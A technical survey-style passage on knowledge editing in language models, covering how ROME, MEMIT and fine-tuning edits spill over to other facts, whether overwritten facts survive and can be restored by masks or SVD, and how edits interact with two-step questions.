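Training can lower the loss by raising the answer's logit or by lowering all the others. *KLOD* (2026) identifies two problems with that. Lowering other tokens' logits can change answers that the edit wasn't meant to affect, and the loss keeps falling as the answer's probability rises, even when the answer is already likely. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 still cuts the loss by 90%.

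### Who created the Platform Controller Hub?

Yao and colleagues used ROME and FT-M to make GPT-2 Medium complete "Platform Controller Hub was created by" with "Intel". This is correct because the hub is an Intel chip, but the unedited model gave "Intel" a probability near zero. They extracted the knowledge circuit again after each edit and compared it with the original.

Before the edit, mover head L15H3 attended to "controller" and, under the logit lens, output the same word. After ROME, it output "Intel". The answer built up over several layers, reached the top rank by layer 15, and then became much more probable. This resembles extraction in the France circuit. ROME adds "Intel" to the properties at the subject's position, and an existing head carries it to the end of the prompt.

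The head's new output could have two causes. ROME writes its value at the last subject token, "Hub", so L15H3 may now attend there instead of to "controller". Or it may attend to the same tokens as before but read different information from them. Comparing the head's attention weights before and after the edit would show which happened.

By contrast, with FT-M at layer 0, the output of MLP 0 alone gave "Intel" a logit above 10, which immediately made it the top-ranked token in the residual stream. The logit lens is unreliable this early, but the high score still matters because layer 0's output stays in the stream unless a later component cancels it. With edits at layers 6, 12 and 18, the new answer's rank also jumped at the edited layer under FT-M, but peaked a few layers later under ROME. FT-M edits therefore seem to bypass much of the recall process that ROME relies on.

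Both edited models also answered "Intel" when Yao and colleagues asked who created Windows Server, a Microsoft product.

This example shows that an edit made with either method can also alter a fact nobody meant to change. We can't tell from one example how often this happens, or how far the damage extends, because the two prompts are so similar. Both name a computing product and ask who created it. If the edited model also said that Intel created the Eiffel Tower, the wording "created by" would be a likely trigger. If it answered "Intel" to other questions about Windows Server, the similarity between the subjects would be a likely trigger.

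The same wrong answer may also have a different cause in each model. At the last token, an MLP in layer 0 has little information to use, because it receives only that token's embedding and what one layer of attention has added. If FT-M trained this layer to write "Intel" after "created by", it would do so for many subjects. ROME's edit depends on the subject's key, so the more likely cause there is that "Windows Server" and "Platform Controller Hub" have similar keys.

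### One matrix for every input

The ROME formula makes it possible to calculate this second kind of spillover. For any other input with key $k$, the edit changes the layer's output by:

$$\hat{W}k - Wk = \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} k}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}\,(v_* - Wk_*)$$

Every input therefore receives a fraction of the full edit that depends on how much its key overlaps with the edited key. The output would stay the same only if that fraction were exactly zero.

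The matrix $C$ keeps the fraction small for inputs that share only common activity with the edited key. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the first has four times the average squared activation of the second, so $C$ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The edited key is (1, 1). An input with key (1, 0) shares only the common neuron and receives 0.25/1.25, or 20%, of the edit. An input with key (0, 1) shares only the rarer neuron and receives 80%. Without $C$, either input would receive 50%. The formula therefore reduces the edit's effect on typical inputs but increases it on inputs that share the edited subject's unusual features, as another computing product might.

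A fraction of the vector for "Intel" changes the answer only if later components pass it on and it outweighs the correct answer. But those components often help recall many facts. Several of Yao and colleagues' circuits share heads, for example, and a head that extracts the company for one product will probably do so for another.

Other facts about the edited subject are at even greater risk. ROME's key represents only the subject, not the relation. When a prompt names the subject first, the key can't include the relation, because tokens can't attend to later ones. The edited vector therefore appears whether the question is about the Eiffel Tower's city, height or architect, and only the later heads can keep "Rome" out of the answer. The only safeguard during editing is the prompt "Eiffel Tower is a", which covers few of these questions.

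### Attention drawn to the edited subject

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, tested what happens when the edited subject appears in the prompt. They made 1,683 edits, one fact at a time, and added two tests to the usual ones. In the first, the prompt is about another property of the same subject, such as the Eiffel Tower's colour. In the second, the edited sentence comes before an unfinished sentence about a related subject: "Eiffel Tower is located in New York. The Louvre Museum is located in". A model passes either test if it gives the true answer a higher probability than the edited object (New York in these examples).

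These are the pass rates for GPT-J, in percent, with and without the remedy described below:

| Model | Paraphrases | Neighbours | Other properties of the subject | Neighbours after the edited sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 17.7 | 82.4 | 79.7 | 62.0 |
| ROME | 99.6 | 80.3 | 11.9 | 30.4 |
| ROME with remedy | 96.4 | 80.9 | 27.8 | 49.4 |
| MEMIT | 95.5 | 81.4 | 25.8 | 38.0 |
| MEMIT with remedy | 93.2 | 81.4 | 34.7 | 47.4 |

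After a ROME edit, the model prefers the edited object in almost nine out of ten questions about the subject's other properties. On these questions, the edited object had an average probability of 48.4%, compared with 3.3% for the true answer. Both methods still appear nearly harmless on the ordinary neighbour test. Standard tests can miss the errors on other properties because, as Wang and colleagues point out, a model can score well by recognising the subject and giving the new object regardless of the relation.

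To find the cause, they ran the unedited model on the second test and replaced some of its internal values with values from the edited model. The full edit lowered the probability of the correct answer by 5.26 percentage points. Copying MLP outputs over six layers lowered it by up to 4.59 points, with the largest effect near the edited layer. Copying attention outputs in the middle and upper layers lowered it by up to 3.74 points. These two effects add up to more than the effect of the full edit, so they are probably parts of one process in which the edited MLP changes the subject's representation and later attention heads respond to that change.

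In response, the heads attend too strongly to the subject. Wang and colleagues measured how much each head's attention from the last token to the subject changed, took the largest change in each layer, and added these up. The total correlated with the probability of the edited object at 0.55 when the edited sentence came first and 0.53 for other properties of the subject. Adding up the changes of all heads gave lower correlations, 0.43 and 0.50, so a few heads with extreme changes seem to matter most.

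A correlation can't show that attention causes the errors, so they also ran the edited model with the unedited model's attention weights in ten consecutive middle and upper layers. The probability of the wrong answer fell by 54.0% in one test and 89.6% in the other. The edited MLP was still in place, so this is strong evidence that over-attention causes much of the failure.

Their remedy, Selective Attention Drift Restriction, changes the search for $v_*$. A head comes under the restriction if its attention from the last token to the subject exceeds that of every head in the same layer of the unedited model. For those heads, the search adds a penalty:

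$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SADR}}(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}\sum_{l}\sum_{h \in H_l} D_{\text{KL}}\big(A_{l,h} \,\|\, A^{z}_{l,h}\big)$$

Here $A_{l,h}$ is the normal attention distribution from the last token for head $h$ in layer $l$, and $A^z_{l,h}$ is the same distribution with the candidate value $z$ in place. $H_l$ is the set of restricted heads, and the average is over $N$ prompts. Restricting only these heads worked better than restricting every head, presumably because attention has to change somewhat for the model to use the new fact.

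The remedy more than doubles ROME's pass rate for other properties, to 27.8%, compared with 79.7% for the unedited model. It also lowers the score on paraphrases by about three points. On Llama 3 8B, the pass rate for other properties rises from 29.4% to 47.7%, compared with 92.7% before the edit. Some of the remaining errors may come from the edited vector itself, which can promote the new object even when attention is normal.

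The Windows Server prompt never mentions the Platform Controller Hub, so over-attention alone can't explain the answer. The shared matrix is the more plausible cause for such prompts.

### From one edit to ten thousand

A single edit by ROME or MEMIT does little damage to neighbouring facts on average, but severely damages other facts about the same subject. Making many edits to one model damages neighbouring facts too.

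In MEMIT's main test, Meng and colleagues wrote 10,000 CounterFact facts into GPT-J. The edited model still ranked the new answer above the old one in 98.9% of cases, but its pass rate on neighbours fell from 83.5% before editing to 73.7%. In the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, the pass rate on neighbours fell from 81.6% to 70.8%.

ROME, which had to make the edits one after another, did well up to ten edits and had begun to degrade by 32. After 10,000 edits, it scored about 50% on new facts, paraphrases and neighbours, which is what a model that had lost all relevant knowledge would score by chance, because each test compares two objects. Fine-tuning taught the model 99.4% of the new facts, but the model passed only 46.9% of the neighbour tests and its text became extremely repetitive.

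Some of MEMIT's advantage comes from computing all the changes together. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) removed this advantage by applying 2,000 CounterFact edits one at a time. Performance on neighbours declined continuously, as it did with ROME. ROME lost almost three times as many earlier edits as MEMIT, and was more prone to single edits that destabilise the whole model. Both methods' formulas protect old knowledge through an average over ordinary text, which gives little protection to a fact added a few edits earlier.

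Careful fine-tuning can limit the side effects, but the edits then generalize less well. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared it with a version of MEMIT in models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. The two methods preserved unrelated knowledge about equally well, but MEMIT's edits carried over to paraphrases much better. Meng and colleagues had found the same trade-off in GPT-2 XL four years earlier, so it doesn't seem specific to one type of language model.

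### One edit seen through learned features

Pass rates record only which of two answers scores higher, so an edit could disturb the computation behind a neighbouring fact without changing the pass rate. Friedman and Song examined the computation itself with Circuit-Diff, which compares attribution graphs from before and after an edit. They used MEMIT to make 500 CounterFact edits to layers 3 to 10 of Gemma-2-2B, each in a separate copy of the model. They used the same transcoder for both graphs so that they could match features between them.

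This requires the transcoder, which was trained on the unedited model, to describe the edited model too. In 20 trials with single edits, they checked how much of the computation went through the transcoder's features and how much went through error nodes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the stricter of their two measures fell by a median of about 0.3 on the edited prompt, and the more lenient one fell by about 0.06. Neither changed noticeably on neighbouring facts.

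This is good evidence that a single edit has fairly limited side effects. It doesn't guarantee correct answers, because a model could produce a wrong answer using familiar features, and the scores would still look normal.

By a simple count on the edited prompt, 94.4% of the nodes in the edited graph (each a feature at one token position) were new, and 27.2% of those in the original graph had disappeared. To discount ordinary changes in activation, Friedman and Song measured how much activations changed on neighbouring facts and used the 99th percentile of those changes as a threshold. By this measure, 14.0% of nodes were gained and 3.2% were lost. Only about 1% of nodes on neighbouring prompts exceed the threshold, by construction, so the edited prompt does change much more than its neighbours. The percentages depend on the chosen percentile, which the researchers did not tune systematically.

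The main example edits the model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris. After the edit, new features appeared at the last token of the tower's name in layers 7 to 10, which are inside the edited range, and at the end of the prompt in late layers. Features for the old answer disappeared from layers 15 to 25 at the end of the prompt, including one that normally responds to text such as "Louvre Museum in Paris". In layer 17, a new feature at the subject's position promotes "Italy", which fits the idea that the edit changes the subject's representation and later heads read the result.

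The other gained features concern Roman history, the myth of Romulus and Remus, and rival popes. The lost features include one for the events of 1789 and one for French cities such as Le Havre and Lyon. A one-word change of location therefore affects much of what the model associates with the two cities. This isn't necessarily damage, because any prompt about Rome may activate the gained features. Running the unedited model on "The Colosseum is located in the city of" would show how many of them a prompt about Rome normally activates.

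Some features reflect the editing method more than any fact. One such feature ranked near the top in 12 of the 25 edits that Friedman and Song examined closely. It sat at the subject's position within the edited layers, and its typical contexts made no sense. Friedman and Song advise readers to discount such features.

They also tested the selected features causally on 24 edits. Activating the top 5% of gained features in the unedited model raised the new answer's logit by 9.98 relative to the average token, compared with 5.90 for an equal number of features chosen for their overall influence in the graph. The two selections suppressed the old answer about equally well (−42.4 and −41.3), so comparing graphs is mainly useful for finding what an edit adds.

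This evidence of containment agrees with Wang and colleagues' results. Their neighbour-test results also barely changed after one edit, and the failures occurred when the prompt included the subject. Friedman and Song's neighbouring prompts leave the subject out, so applying Circuit-Diff to a question about the Eiffel Tower's height would be a much harder test of containment.

The effects of one edit were contained, but the effects of many edits may not be. When ten facts were edited in one model, the stricter quality measure on edited prompts fell from 0.47 to 0.36, and it stayed near 0.35 with up to 1,000 edited facts. The drop could come from damage to the model or only from a growing mismatch between the model and the transcoder.

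### Where a fact seems to be stored and where to edit it

Meng and colleagues chose ROME's layer by causal tracing, the method that restores internal values after adding noise to the subject. It seems natural that an edit should work best where tracing finds the fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For each fact and layer, Hase and colleagues measured how much of the lost probability they could recover by restoring MLP outputs around that layer. They then made a ROME edit at the same layer and calculated its success as a share of the largest possible gain:

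$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

If an edit raises the new answer's probability from 0.02 to 0.51, the score is 0.49/0.98, or 0.5.

At layer 6, the layer usually edited in GPT-J, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect brought this to 94.8%. Many facts appeared to be in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but edits in layers 4 to 9 changed them.

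This is partly because ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found that tracing still explained little when they used paraphrase and neighbour scores, edited with MEMIT or fine-tuning, or tested GPT-2 XL. They also tried tasks closer to tracing itself, such as erasing a fact or making the model produce it from a noisy subject. Tracing added at most about 3 percentage points to the explained variation.

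Tracing still has some use despite this result. Averaged over many facts, ROME's edits in GPT-2 XL generalised best in the middle layers and at the last subject token, much as tracing had suggested. But tracing doesn't predict which layer is best to edit for a particular fact. Hase and colleagues caution that their data consist of short factual prompts and that neither model they tested has more than 6 billion parameters.

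They suggest that an edit can override what other layers contribute. This is plausible because a strong enough vector from one layer can outweigh weaker support for the old answer from several others. FT-M at layer 0 is an extreme case, since it produces a logit above 10 for "Intel", which only a large contribution from later layers could reverse. Yao and colleagues see the Intel case as support for this view and suggest that edits may add a signal to the circuit without changing what the model had stored. If so, the old fact could still be in the weights.

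## Whether the old fact survives an edit

If an edit only adds a signal to the circuit, as Yao and colleagues suggest, cancelling that signal should bring back the old answer. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) used the same intervention on thousands of edits to test this. They concluded that ROME and MEMIT suppress the old fact without overwriting it.

Part of that conclusion follows from how the methods work. ROME changes the MLP in only one of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers, so whatever the other layers contribute to the old fact is still in their weights. The edited matrix is the old matrix plus an update, so anyone who knew the update could subtract it to restore the original. It is harder to establish whether the edited model can still produce the old answer, and whether that answer comes from the model or from the method used to recover it.

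### One mask for thousands of edits

The mask is a grid of ones and zeros with the same shape as the edited matrix. Multiplying the two entry by entry keeps the weights where the mask is one and sets the rest to zero. This removes a weight's original value along with the edit. If an edit raised a weight from 0.30 to 0.32, a zero in the mask changes it to 0 and doesn't restore 0.30.

Holmov and colleagues made 3,000 separate ROME edits from ten CounterFact relations and trained a single mask to work on all the resulting matrices. They tested it on 1,700 other edits from the same relations. For MEMIT, they wrote 1,000 facts into a model at once, trained a mask on the last edited layer, and tested it on another batch of 1,000.

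The training had three aims: to make the old object more probable than the new one, to remove few weights, and to keep the model's output close to that of the unedited model. With $s$ for the share of weights removed, $o$ for the old object and $o^*$ for the new one, the loss is:

$$\mathcal{L} = \beta\, D_{\text{KL}} + \max(0,\; s - 0.10) + \max\!\left(0,\; 3 - \log\frac{P(o)}{P(o^*)}\right)$$

The first term measures the distance from the unedited model's output. The second is zero if the mask removes at most 10% of the weights, and the third is zero once the old object is about 20 times as probable as the new one ($e^3 \approx 20$). Training can miss the 10% target. For example, the mask for ROME edits in Qwen2.5 removes 15.3%.

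Since the training uses the old answers, success on the training edits would prove little. These are the results for unseen edits:

| Method and model | Weights removed from the layer | Old object preferred | Top token matches unedited model | Perplexity: unedited, edited, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% | 17.8, 44.5, 25.7 |
| ROME, LLaMA-3.2 3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% | 9.5, 9.6, 10.1 |
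| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% | 7.4, 8.1, 7.8 |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% | 17.8, 17.9, 19.0 |
| MEMIT, LLaMA-3.2 3B | 8.8% | 78% | 65% | 9.5, 10.8, 12.5 |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 70% | 60% | 7.4, 7.7, 7.7 |

Without the mask, the edited models preferred the old object in at most 7.2% of cases, and usually in fewer than 2%. One set of weight positions therefore matters for many edits.

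Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, here a sample of Wikipedia articles. A perplexity of 17.8 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 18 equally likely tokens. In GPT-2 XL, the mask undoes about 70% of the damage that ROME does on average. In the worst case listed, a single edit raised perplexity to 21.8 million and the mask brought it down to 55. The average perplexity of 44.5 after a ROME edit must omit that case or use another method, because an ordinary average that included it would be much higher. In LLaMA-3.2, the mask raises perplexity above its level after the edit, with both ROME and MEMIT, so it must remove something the model needs as well as whatever sustains the edit.

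### An amplified signal and the attention that reads it

To explain the result, Holmov and colleagues used the logit lens to measure how much each MLP and attention layer contributes to the answer's logit. In GPT-2 XL, ROME raised the edited layer's MLP contribution from 0.13 to 4.55, and the attention layers shortly after that layer also contributed much more. In LLaMA-3.2, the edited layer's contribution grew only modestly, but attention contributions rose sharply in layers 19 to 21. Later MLPs' contributions followed similar curves for old and new facts. With the mask in place, the attention spikes shrank or disappeared.

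On this account, the edit writes an amplified signal, and later attention heads attend to it so strongly that the old fact doesn't reach the output. The later MLPs still process the old fact.

The claim about attention is better supported than the one about MLPs, since Wang and colleagues had already reduced an edit's unwanted effects by restoring normal attention. But Holmov and colleagues measured what the attention layers write, and a head will write more of the new answer if the signal it reads is stronger, even if its attention hasn't changed. The claim about MLPs rests on similar-looking curves, which don't show that those layers carry the old fact. In *The Anatomy of an Edit*, Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) traced edits to individual neurons and found instead that attention in the middle and late layers mostly promotes the new answer, while attention and MLP layers together suppress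 the old one.

Holmov and colleagues also ran ROME with the mask already in place. Edits succeeded in 38% of cases, compared with 98% normally. The researchers concluded that the masked weights are necessary for editing. That may be true of ROME as it stands, but an edit calculated to fit the mask might succeed more often. ROME calculates each edit as if it could write to the whole matrix, so some edits may have failed because the mask deleted part of the change. Testing a random mask of the same size would show how much of the drop comes from removing these particular weights.

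The masked weights cluster in a few of the layer's output dimensions, and in GPT-2 XL the mask removes 74.6% of the weights that feed one of them. ROME changed only 18% of the masked weights by a large amount. By the study's measure, the update at masked positions is about a tenth as large as across the whole matrix. The mask mostly deletes weights that the edit barely changed, which suggests that it blocks a route the edit depends on and leaves most of the edit itself in place.

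Unedited models may use the same route. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) trained masks of this kind for five editing methods and applied them to unedited models. GPT-2 XL normally recalled 21.7% of the test facts, but only 4.4 to 14.3% with a mask. Recall fell less in GPT-J and hardly changed in Llama 3 8B.

### What a restored preference shows

An old object can be more probable than the new one without being a likely answer. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.002 to the old object, "Paris", and 0.001 to the new one, "Rome". The edit then counts as reversed, though the model would almost certainly output neither. A model with no information about the subject would also assign the old object a higher probability about half the time.

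Even before editing, GPT-2 XL gave many of these facts a low probability. In Holmov and colleagues' sample, the unedited model gave the old object an average probability of only 4.5%. It also failed many of Meng and colleagues' neighbour tests, which make the same kind of comparison. A score of 82% may therefore be close to a full restoration. But the edited model often regains only a slight preference for the old object, which few people would call knowledge.

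Matching the unedited model's top token is a stricter test of reversal, but it doesn't test recall either. One prompt in a later study, about a jazz pianist, reads "Sal Mosca is incredible at". The unedited GPT-2 XL continues with "what he does", the edited model with "singing opera", and the repaired model with "what he does" again. The repair removed the edit, but the restored text contains no fact about Mosca's work. To test whether facts survive, researchers would need to restrict the sample to facts the model recalled correctly before the edit and report how many it recalls after the repair.

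Another problem with the LLaMA-3.2 figures is that the new object's average probability after a ROME edit is only 0.0002, even though the edits changed nearly all of the model's top predictions. The study may have scored a form of the word that the model would not produce at that point, such as one without the space before it. If so, the 79% comes from comparing two very unlikely tokens, and the 72% for matching top tokens is the safer figure.

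### Other relations, models and methods

Training and test edits came from the same ten relations, and the same objects recur within a relation. The mask could therefore have learned which answers are common, such as frequent languages or countries. Holmov and colleagues tested this on 1,000 ROME edits from ten other relations. The old object won in 77% of cases in GPT-2 XL, slightly less than before. In LLaMA-3.2 it won in 59%, not far above the 50% that a model without the fact might reach. They report no such test for Qwen2.5, where the mask removed the most weights and did worst on the original ten relations.

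They tested only ROME and MEMIT. Baser and colleagues extended the test to AlphaEdit, which restricts MEMIT's update to directions that should leave preserved facts unchanged, and to three other variants. On average, the masks restored the unedited model's top token for 73% of unseen edits. Masks trained on one method's edits also worked on another's in about 70% of cases. This is good evidence that these methods share the mechanism, but all five start from MEMIT's calculation, so the results don't extend to fine-tuning methods such as FT-M.

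Baser and colleagues also brought old answers back without changing any weights. They used 1,000 edits to train a short input that goes before the question. On average, this input restored the unedited model's top token for 80% of unseen edits, and a version made of ordinary text did so for 49%. Deleting weights therefore can't explain why the old answers returned, but training the input could still have created them. The same inputs raised average recall in unedited models from 35.8% to 55.1%, so they do more than cancel an edit and may also steer the model towards a factual answer of the right type.

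The input reduced what the edit wrote at the edited layers by 64 to 87%, depending on the model. The reduction was about the same whether or not the old fact returned, so weakening the edit is not always enough to recover the old answer. Baser and colleagues caution that recovery doesn't establish that the old knowledge is intact.

### Reversing edits without knowing the answers

The best evidence that old answers survive comes from a method with no training at all. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, used singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices ordered by size:

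$$\hat{W} = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

ROME's update is also a rank-one matrix, and a large one. In GPT-2 XL, the first term of the sum points in almost exactly the same direction as the update (a cosine similarity of 0.98). Removing that term alone restored the unedited model's next token in 87% of 310 edits, and removing the first eleven terms restored it in 94.5%. The best results for other models were 80% in GPT-J and Llama 3 8B and 63% in Qwen2.5 7B, with 10 to 15 terms removed.

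Nobody supplied the old answers here, so they must have come from the remaining weights. At least for single edits with ROME, the result also contradicts the claim in *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) that such edits are difficult to revert without the original model. It is still hard to choose how many terms to remove, because the best number differs between models and someone without the original can't check it.

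Removing the new answer was easier than restoring the old one. At the best setting for GPT-J, the model still gave the edited answer in 2% of cases, returned the original token in 80%, and produced neither in the other 18%. The edit may have damaged the facts in that last group, or the removed terms may have contained part of them, since those terms also include original weights.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, reversed chosen edits while trying to keep others. Their method places a gate with a value between 0 and 1 on every entry of the leading singular vectors $u_i$ and $v_i$. It trains the gates so that, for the chosen facts, the model's output approaches that of a copy with all the leading terms removed, and it penalises changes at tokens other than the last subject token. The method needs neither the original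 model nor a list of the edits to keep.

They put 100 CounterFact edits into a model and reversed 50. With ROME in GPT-2 XL, the next token matched the original model's for 96% of the reversed facts, up from 21% before the reversal. For the 50 edits they wanted to keep, it still matched the edited model's for 74%, compared with 21% when they removed all the leading terms. Part of each edit must therefore be separable from the other edits, even if they all use a common route to the output.

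Selective reversal worked less well for edits spread over several layers. With MEMIT in Llama 3 8B, it reversed 59% of the unwanted edits and preserved 55% of the others. Using AlphaEdit to edit the 50 facts back is simpler and sometimes worked as well, scoring 85% on both measures for ROME in GPT-2 XL. On a second dataset, ZsRE, the gates preserved 77% of the other edits in that model, while re-editing preserved only 47%. The gating method also requires someone to identify the unwanted edits first, and Jiang and colleagues did not test what happens when edits are misidentified.

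### Old answers that return on their own

Edited models sometimes give the old answer again when extra text comes before the question. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call this superficial editing. With one kind of added context, Llama 3 8B gave the old answer for 55% of ROME edits and 73% of AlphaEdit edits in their test set, although nearly all of these edits passed the usual tests. Xie and colleagues built the set from facts that had already reverted after an edit by ROME, MEMIT or a third method, so these aren't rates for edits in general.

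To find the cause, they ran the edited model with and without the extra text, then copied internal values from the run with the text into the run without it. Two places mattered. At the last subject token, values from earlier layers lowered the new answer's probability, but the old answer didn't build up there and always ranked below the new one in those layers. At the last token of the prompt, values from later layers made the old answer more probable than the new one.

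Certain attention heads in the later layers accounted for much of the second effect. Xie and colleagues selected heads whose output gave the old answer a probability above 10% under the logit lens, then set their outputs to zero. After ROME edits in Llama 3 8B, this lowered the old answer's probability from 57% to 36% and raised the new answer's from 16% to 21%. The old answer was still more likely, so other components must also contribute to it.

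These heads resemble Geva and colleagues' extraction heads, whose weights map subjects to attributes. ROME and MEMIT don't change those weights, so the mapping may survive the edit and could explain why the old answer returns. But the added text was about or mentioned the old answer, so the heads may have copied it from the prompt. Researchers could test for copying by adding similar text about a third, unrelated answer. If the model gave that answer as often as it had given the old one, copying would explain the result.

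### Edits that remove more of the old fact

Other methods seem to change more of what the model represents. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. In one version, they changed only the MLP layers that look up the fact, where an athlete's sport first becomes readable from the model's internal values. In others, they changed components chosen by causal tracing, or the whole model.

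They then trained simple classifiers (probes) to read an athlete's true sport from the model's internal values. After edits guided by causal tracing, the probes still detected the old sport in the early layers almost 100% of the time. After edits to the lookup layers, the probes detected the old sport least often, and they detected the new one in earlier layers and more consistently than in any other version of the model. The models edited in the lookup layers also gave the new answer most often in multiple-choice questions, a format the editing hadn't used.

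A second test measured whether retraining the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes also restored the facts about the other half. If the old facts were only hidden, retraining should bring many of them back. It restored up to 63% of the lost accuracy after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers.

Together, the two tests are fairly strong evidence that the choice of layers affects how much of the old fact remains. They don't prove complete erasure, because a simple probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form, and longer retraining might recover more. The evidence is also narrow, since the probe only has to distinguish three sports. When Guo and colleagues repeated the retraining test on CounterFact edits, retraining recovered almost none of the old facts whichever layers they had changed, so in that case the test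 could not distinguish hidden facts from erased ones.

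## Edited facts in two-step questions

An edit can succeed on the fact itself and still fail when a question needs that fact as one step towards another answer. Yao and colleagues edited a model to change the designer Thierry Mugler's home country from France to China, then asked for the official currency and the capital of Mugler's home country. The model had answered both questions correctly before the edit, but afterwards it answered "China" to both.

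Before the edit, a mover head in the circuit for these questions extracted the final answer, such as the currency. After the edit, the same head extracted "China". The signal for "China" at Mugler's name probably outweighs whatever the words "official currency" would normally select, as in the earlier questions about an edited subject's other properties.

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, measured how often this happens. They used ROME to edit the first step of two-step questions in GPT-J, then counted the model's correct answers before and after removing the first-step answer from its output. After an edit in layer 5, the removal raised the count from 85 to 121, so the first-step answer had blocked 29.8% of the correct answers the model could otherwise give. In the unedited model, the count rose only from 121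 to 125, so 3.2% were blocked. Blocking may therefore account for most of the drop in correct answers after a layer-5 edit.

### One-step and two-step circuits

Yao and colleagues compared the circuit for a two-step question with the circuits for its separate steps. The two-step circuit contained 83% of the nodes and 63% of the edges in the first step's circuit, and 70% of the nodes and 45% of the edges in the second step's. They concluded that the model answers two-step questions with many of the same components it uses for single steps, especially the mover heads.

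The edge figures are the better evidence. If the two-step circuit is about as small as the one-step circuits in GPT-2 Medium, chance alone would produce an edge overlap below 1%. But chance is an easy baseline to exceed here, as it was for reversed relations. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* compared 200 circuits for different multi-step questions in GPT-2 Large and found that they overlapped far more than random circuits of the same size.

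The overlap also can't show that the model takes the steps in order. Yao and colleagues point out that a model could instead merge the two relations, treating "the language of his hometown" as "his mother tongue". Circuits for such merged relations shared 71% of their nodes and 49% of their edges with the two-step circuit, slightly more than the circuits for the second step shared with it.

GPT-2 and TinyLlama could still give the right answer when Yao and colleagues deleted the first step from the prompt, leaving only the subject and the second relation, which makes stepwise reasoning more doubtful. For example, such a prompt would ask for the official currency of Thierry Mugler. If Mugler's name already brings up many things connected with France, the word "currency" may be enough to select one of them without the model working out his home country. The effect was much weaker in an aligned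 model (one trained further to follow instructions), but Yao and colleagues illustrate it with a single case and give no rates.

The models may also have filled in the missing step. *CaKE* (Yao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by selecting questions that LLaMA3-8B could answer without the first relation and then editing the first fact. The model gave the updated final answer in about 65% of cases. A direct association between the subject and the final answer should have kept producing the old answer, so the model usually depended on the intermediate fact. The remaining cases could be direct associations or failed edits.

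This result may not apply to models as small as GPT-2. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models on two-step questions about birth years, and most scored close to random guessing. An advantage began to appear only in the largest runs, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens, and it mostly disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of background text.

### How larger models combine two facts

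Yao, Fang and colleagues studied the process in LLaMA3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B using questions such as "The capital of the country of citizenship of Fyodor Dostoyevsky is". Russia is the intermediate entity, often called the bridge entity. The models had to answer immediately. If a model first writes "Dostoyevsky was a citizen of Russia", it turns the task into two one-step questions, and these findings no longer apply directly.

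They describe three stages:

1. Early layers work out the intermediate entity, "Russia", at the last token of the phrase that describes it ("the country of citizenship of Fyodor Dostoyevsky").
2. In the middle layers, the entity and the second relation, "capital", reach the last token of the prompt.
3. Later layers combine them there into "Moscow".

In questions that LLaMA3 answered correctly, the entity first became detectable at the end of its phrase around layer 6 on average, and at the last token around layer 13. The relation became detectable at the last token around layer 14, and the answer around layer 19. Qwen2.5 showed much the same order, at layers 4, 8, 8 and 16. This supports the proposed sequence, but detecting an item doesn't show that later layers use it.

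Other studies also find that the intermediate entity comes first. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), the logit lens shows the entity with a high probability at the first relation's position by layer 5, before the second step begins. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* identified 54 attention heads in GPT-2 Large with a measurable effect on the intermediate entity or the final answer. Fourteen mainly affected the entity, at a median layer of 23, and nine mainly affected the answer, at a median layer of 31. The other 31 affected both, so the stages overlap considerably. The study measured the effect on the entity with separate one-step questions, so it is unclear whether the same heads supply the entity during a two-step question.

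### Two ways the second step fails

Models can often recall both facts needed for a two-step question but can't combine them. Yao, Fang and colleagues sorted these failures into two groups. In a partial failure, the model gets the original question wrong but correctly answers another that needs the same second fact, for example one about a different Russian. In a complete failure, it gets every such question wrong.

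They looked for the entity, the relation and the answer with a tool called PatchScope. It copies an internal value into a separate prompt that makes the model describe whatever the value represents, and the researchers check whether the description mentions the right thing. These are the shares of questions in which they detected each item, in percent:

| Item and position | LLaMA3: correct | LLaMA3: partial failure | LLaMA3: complete failure | Qwen2.5: correct | Qwen2.5: partial failure | Qwen2.5: complete failure |
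|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity, end of its phrase | 63.1 | 75.2 | 48.7 | 71.2 | 74.1 | 46.7 |
| Entity, last token | 67.8 | 59.8 | 17.7 | 52.9 | 63.7 | 18.9 |
| Relation, last token | 66.9 | 49.0 | 28.1 | 75.8 | 75.2 | 44.8 |
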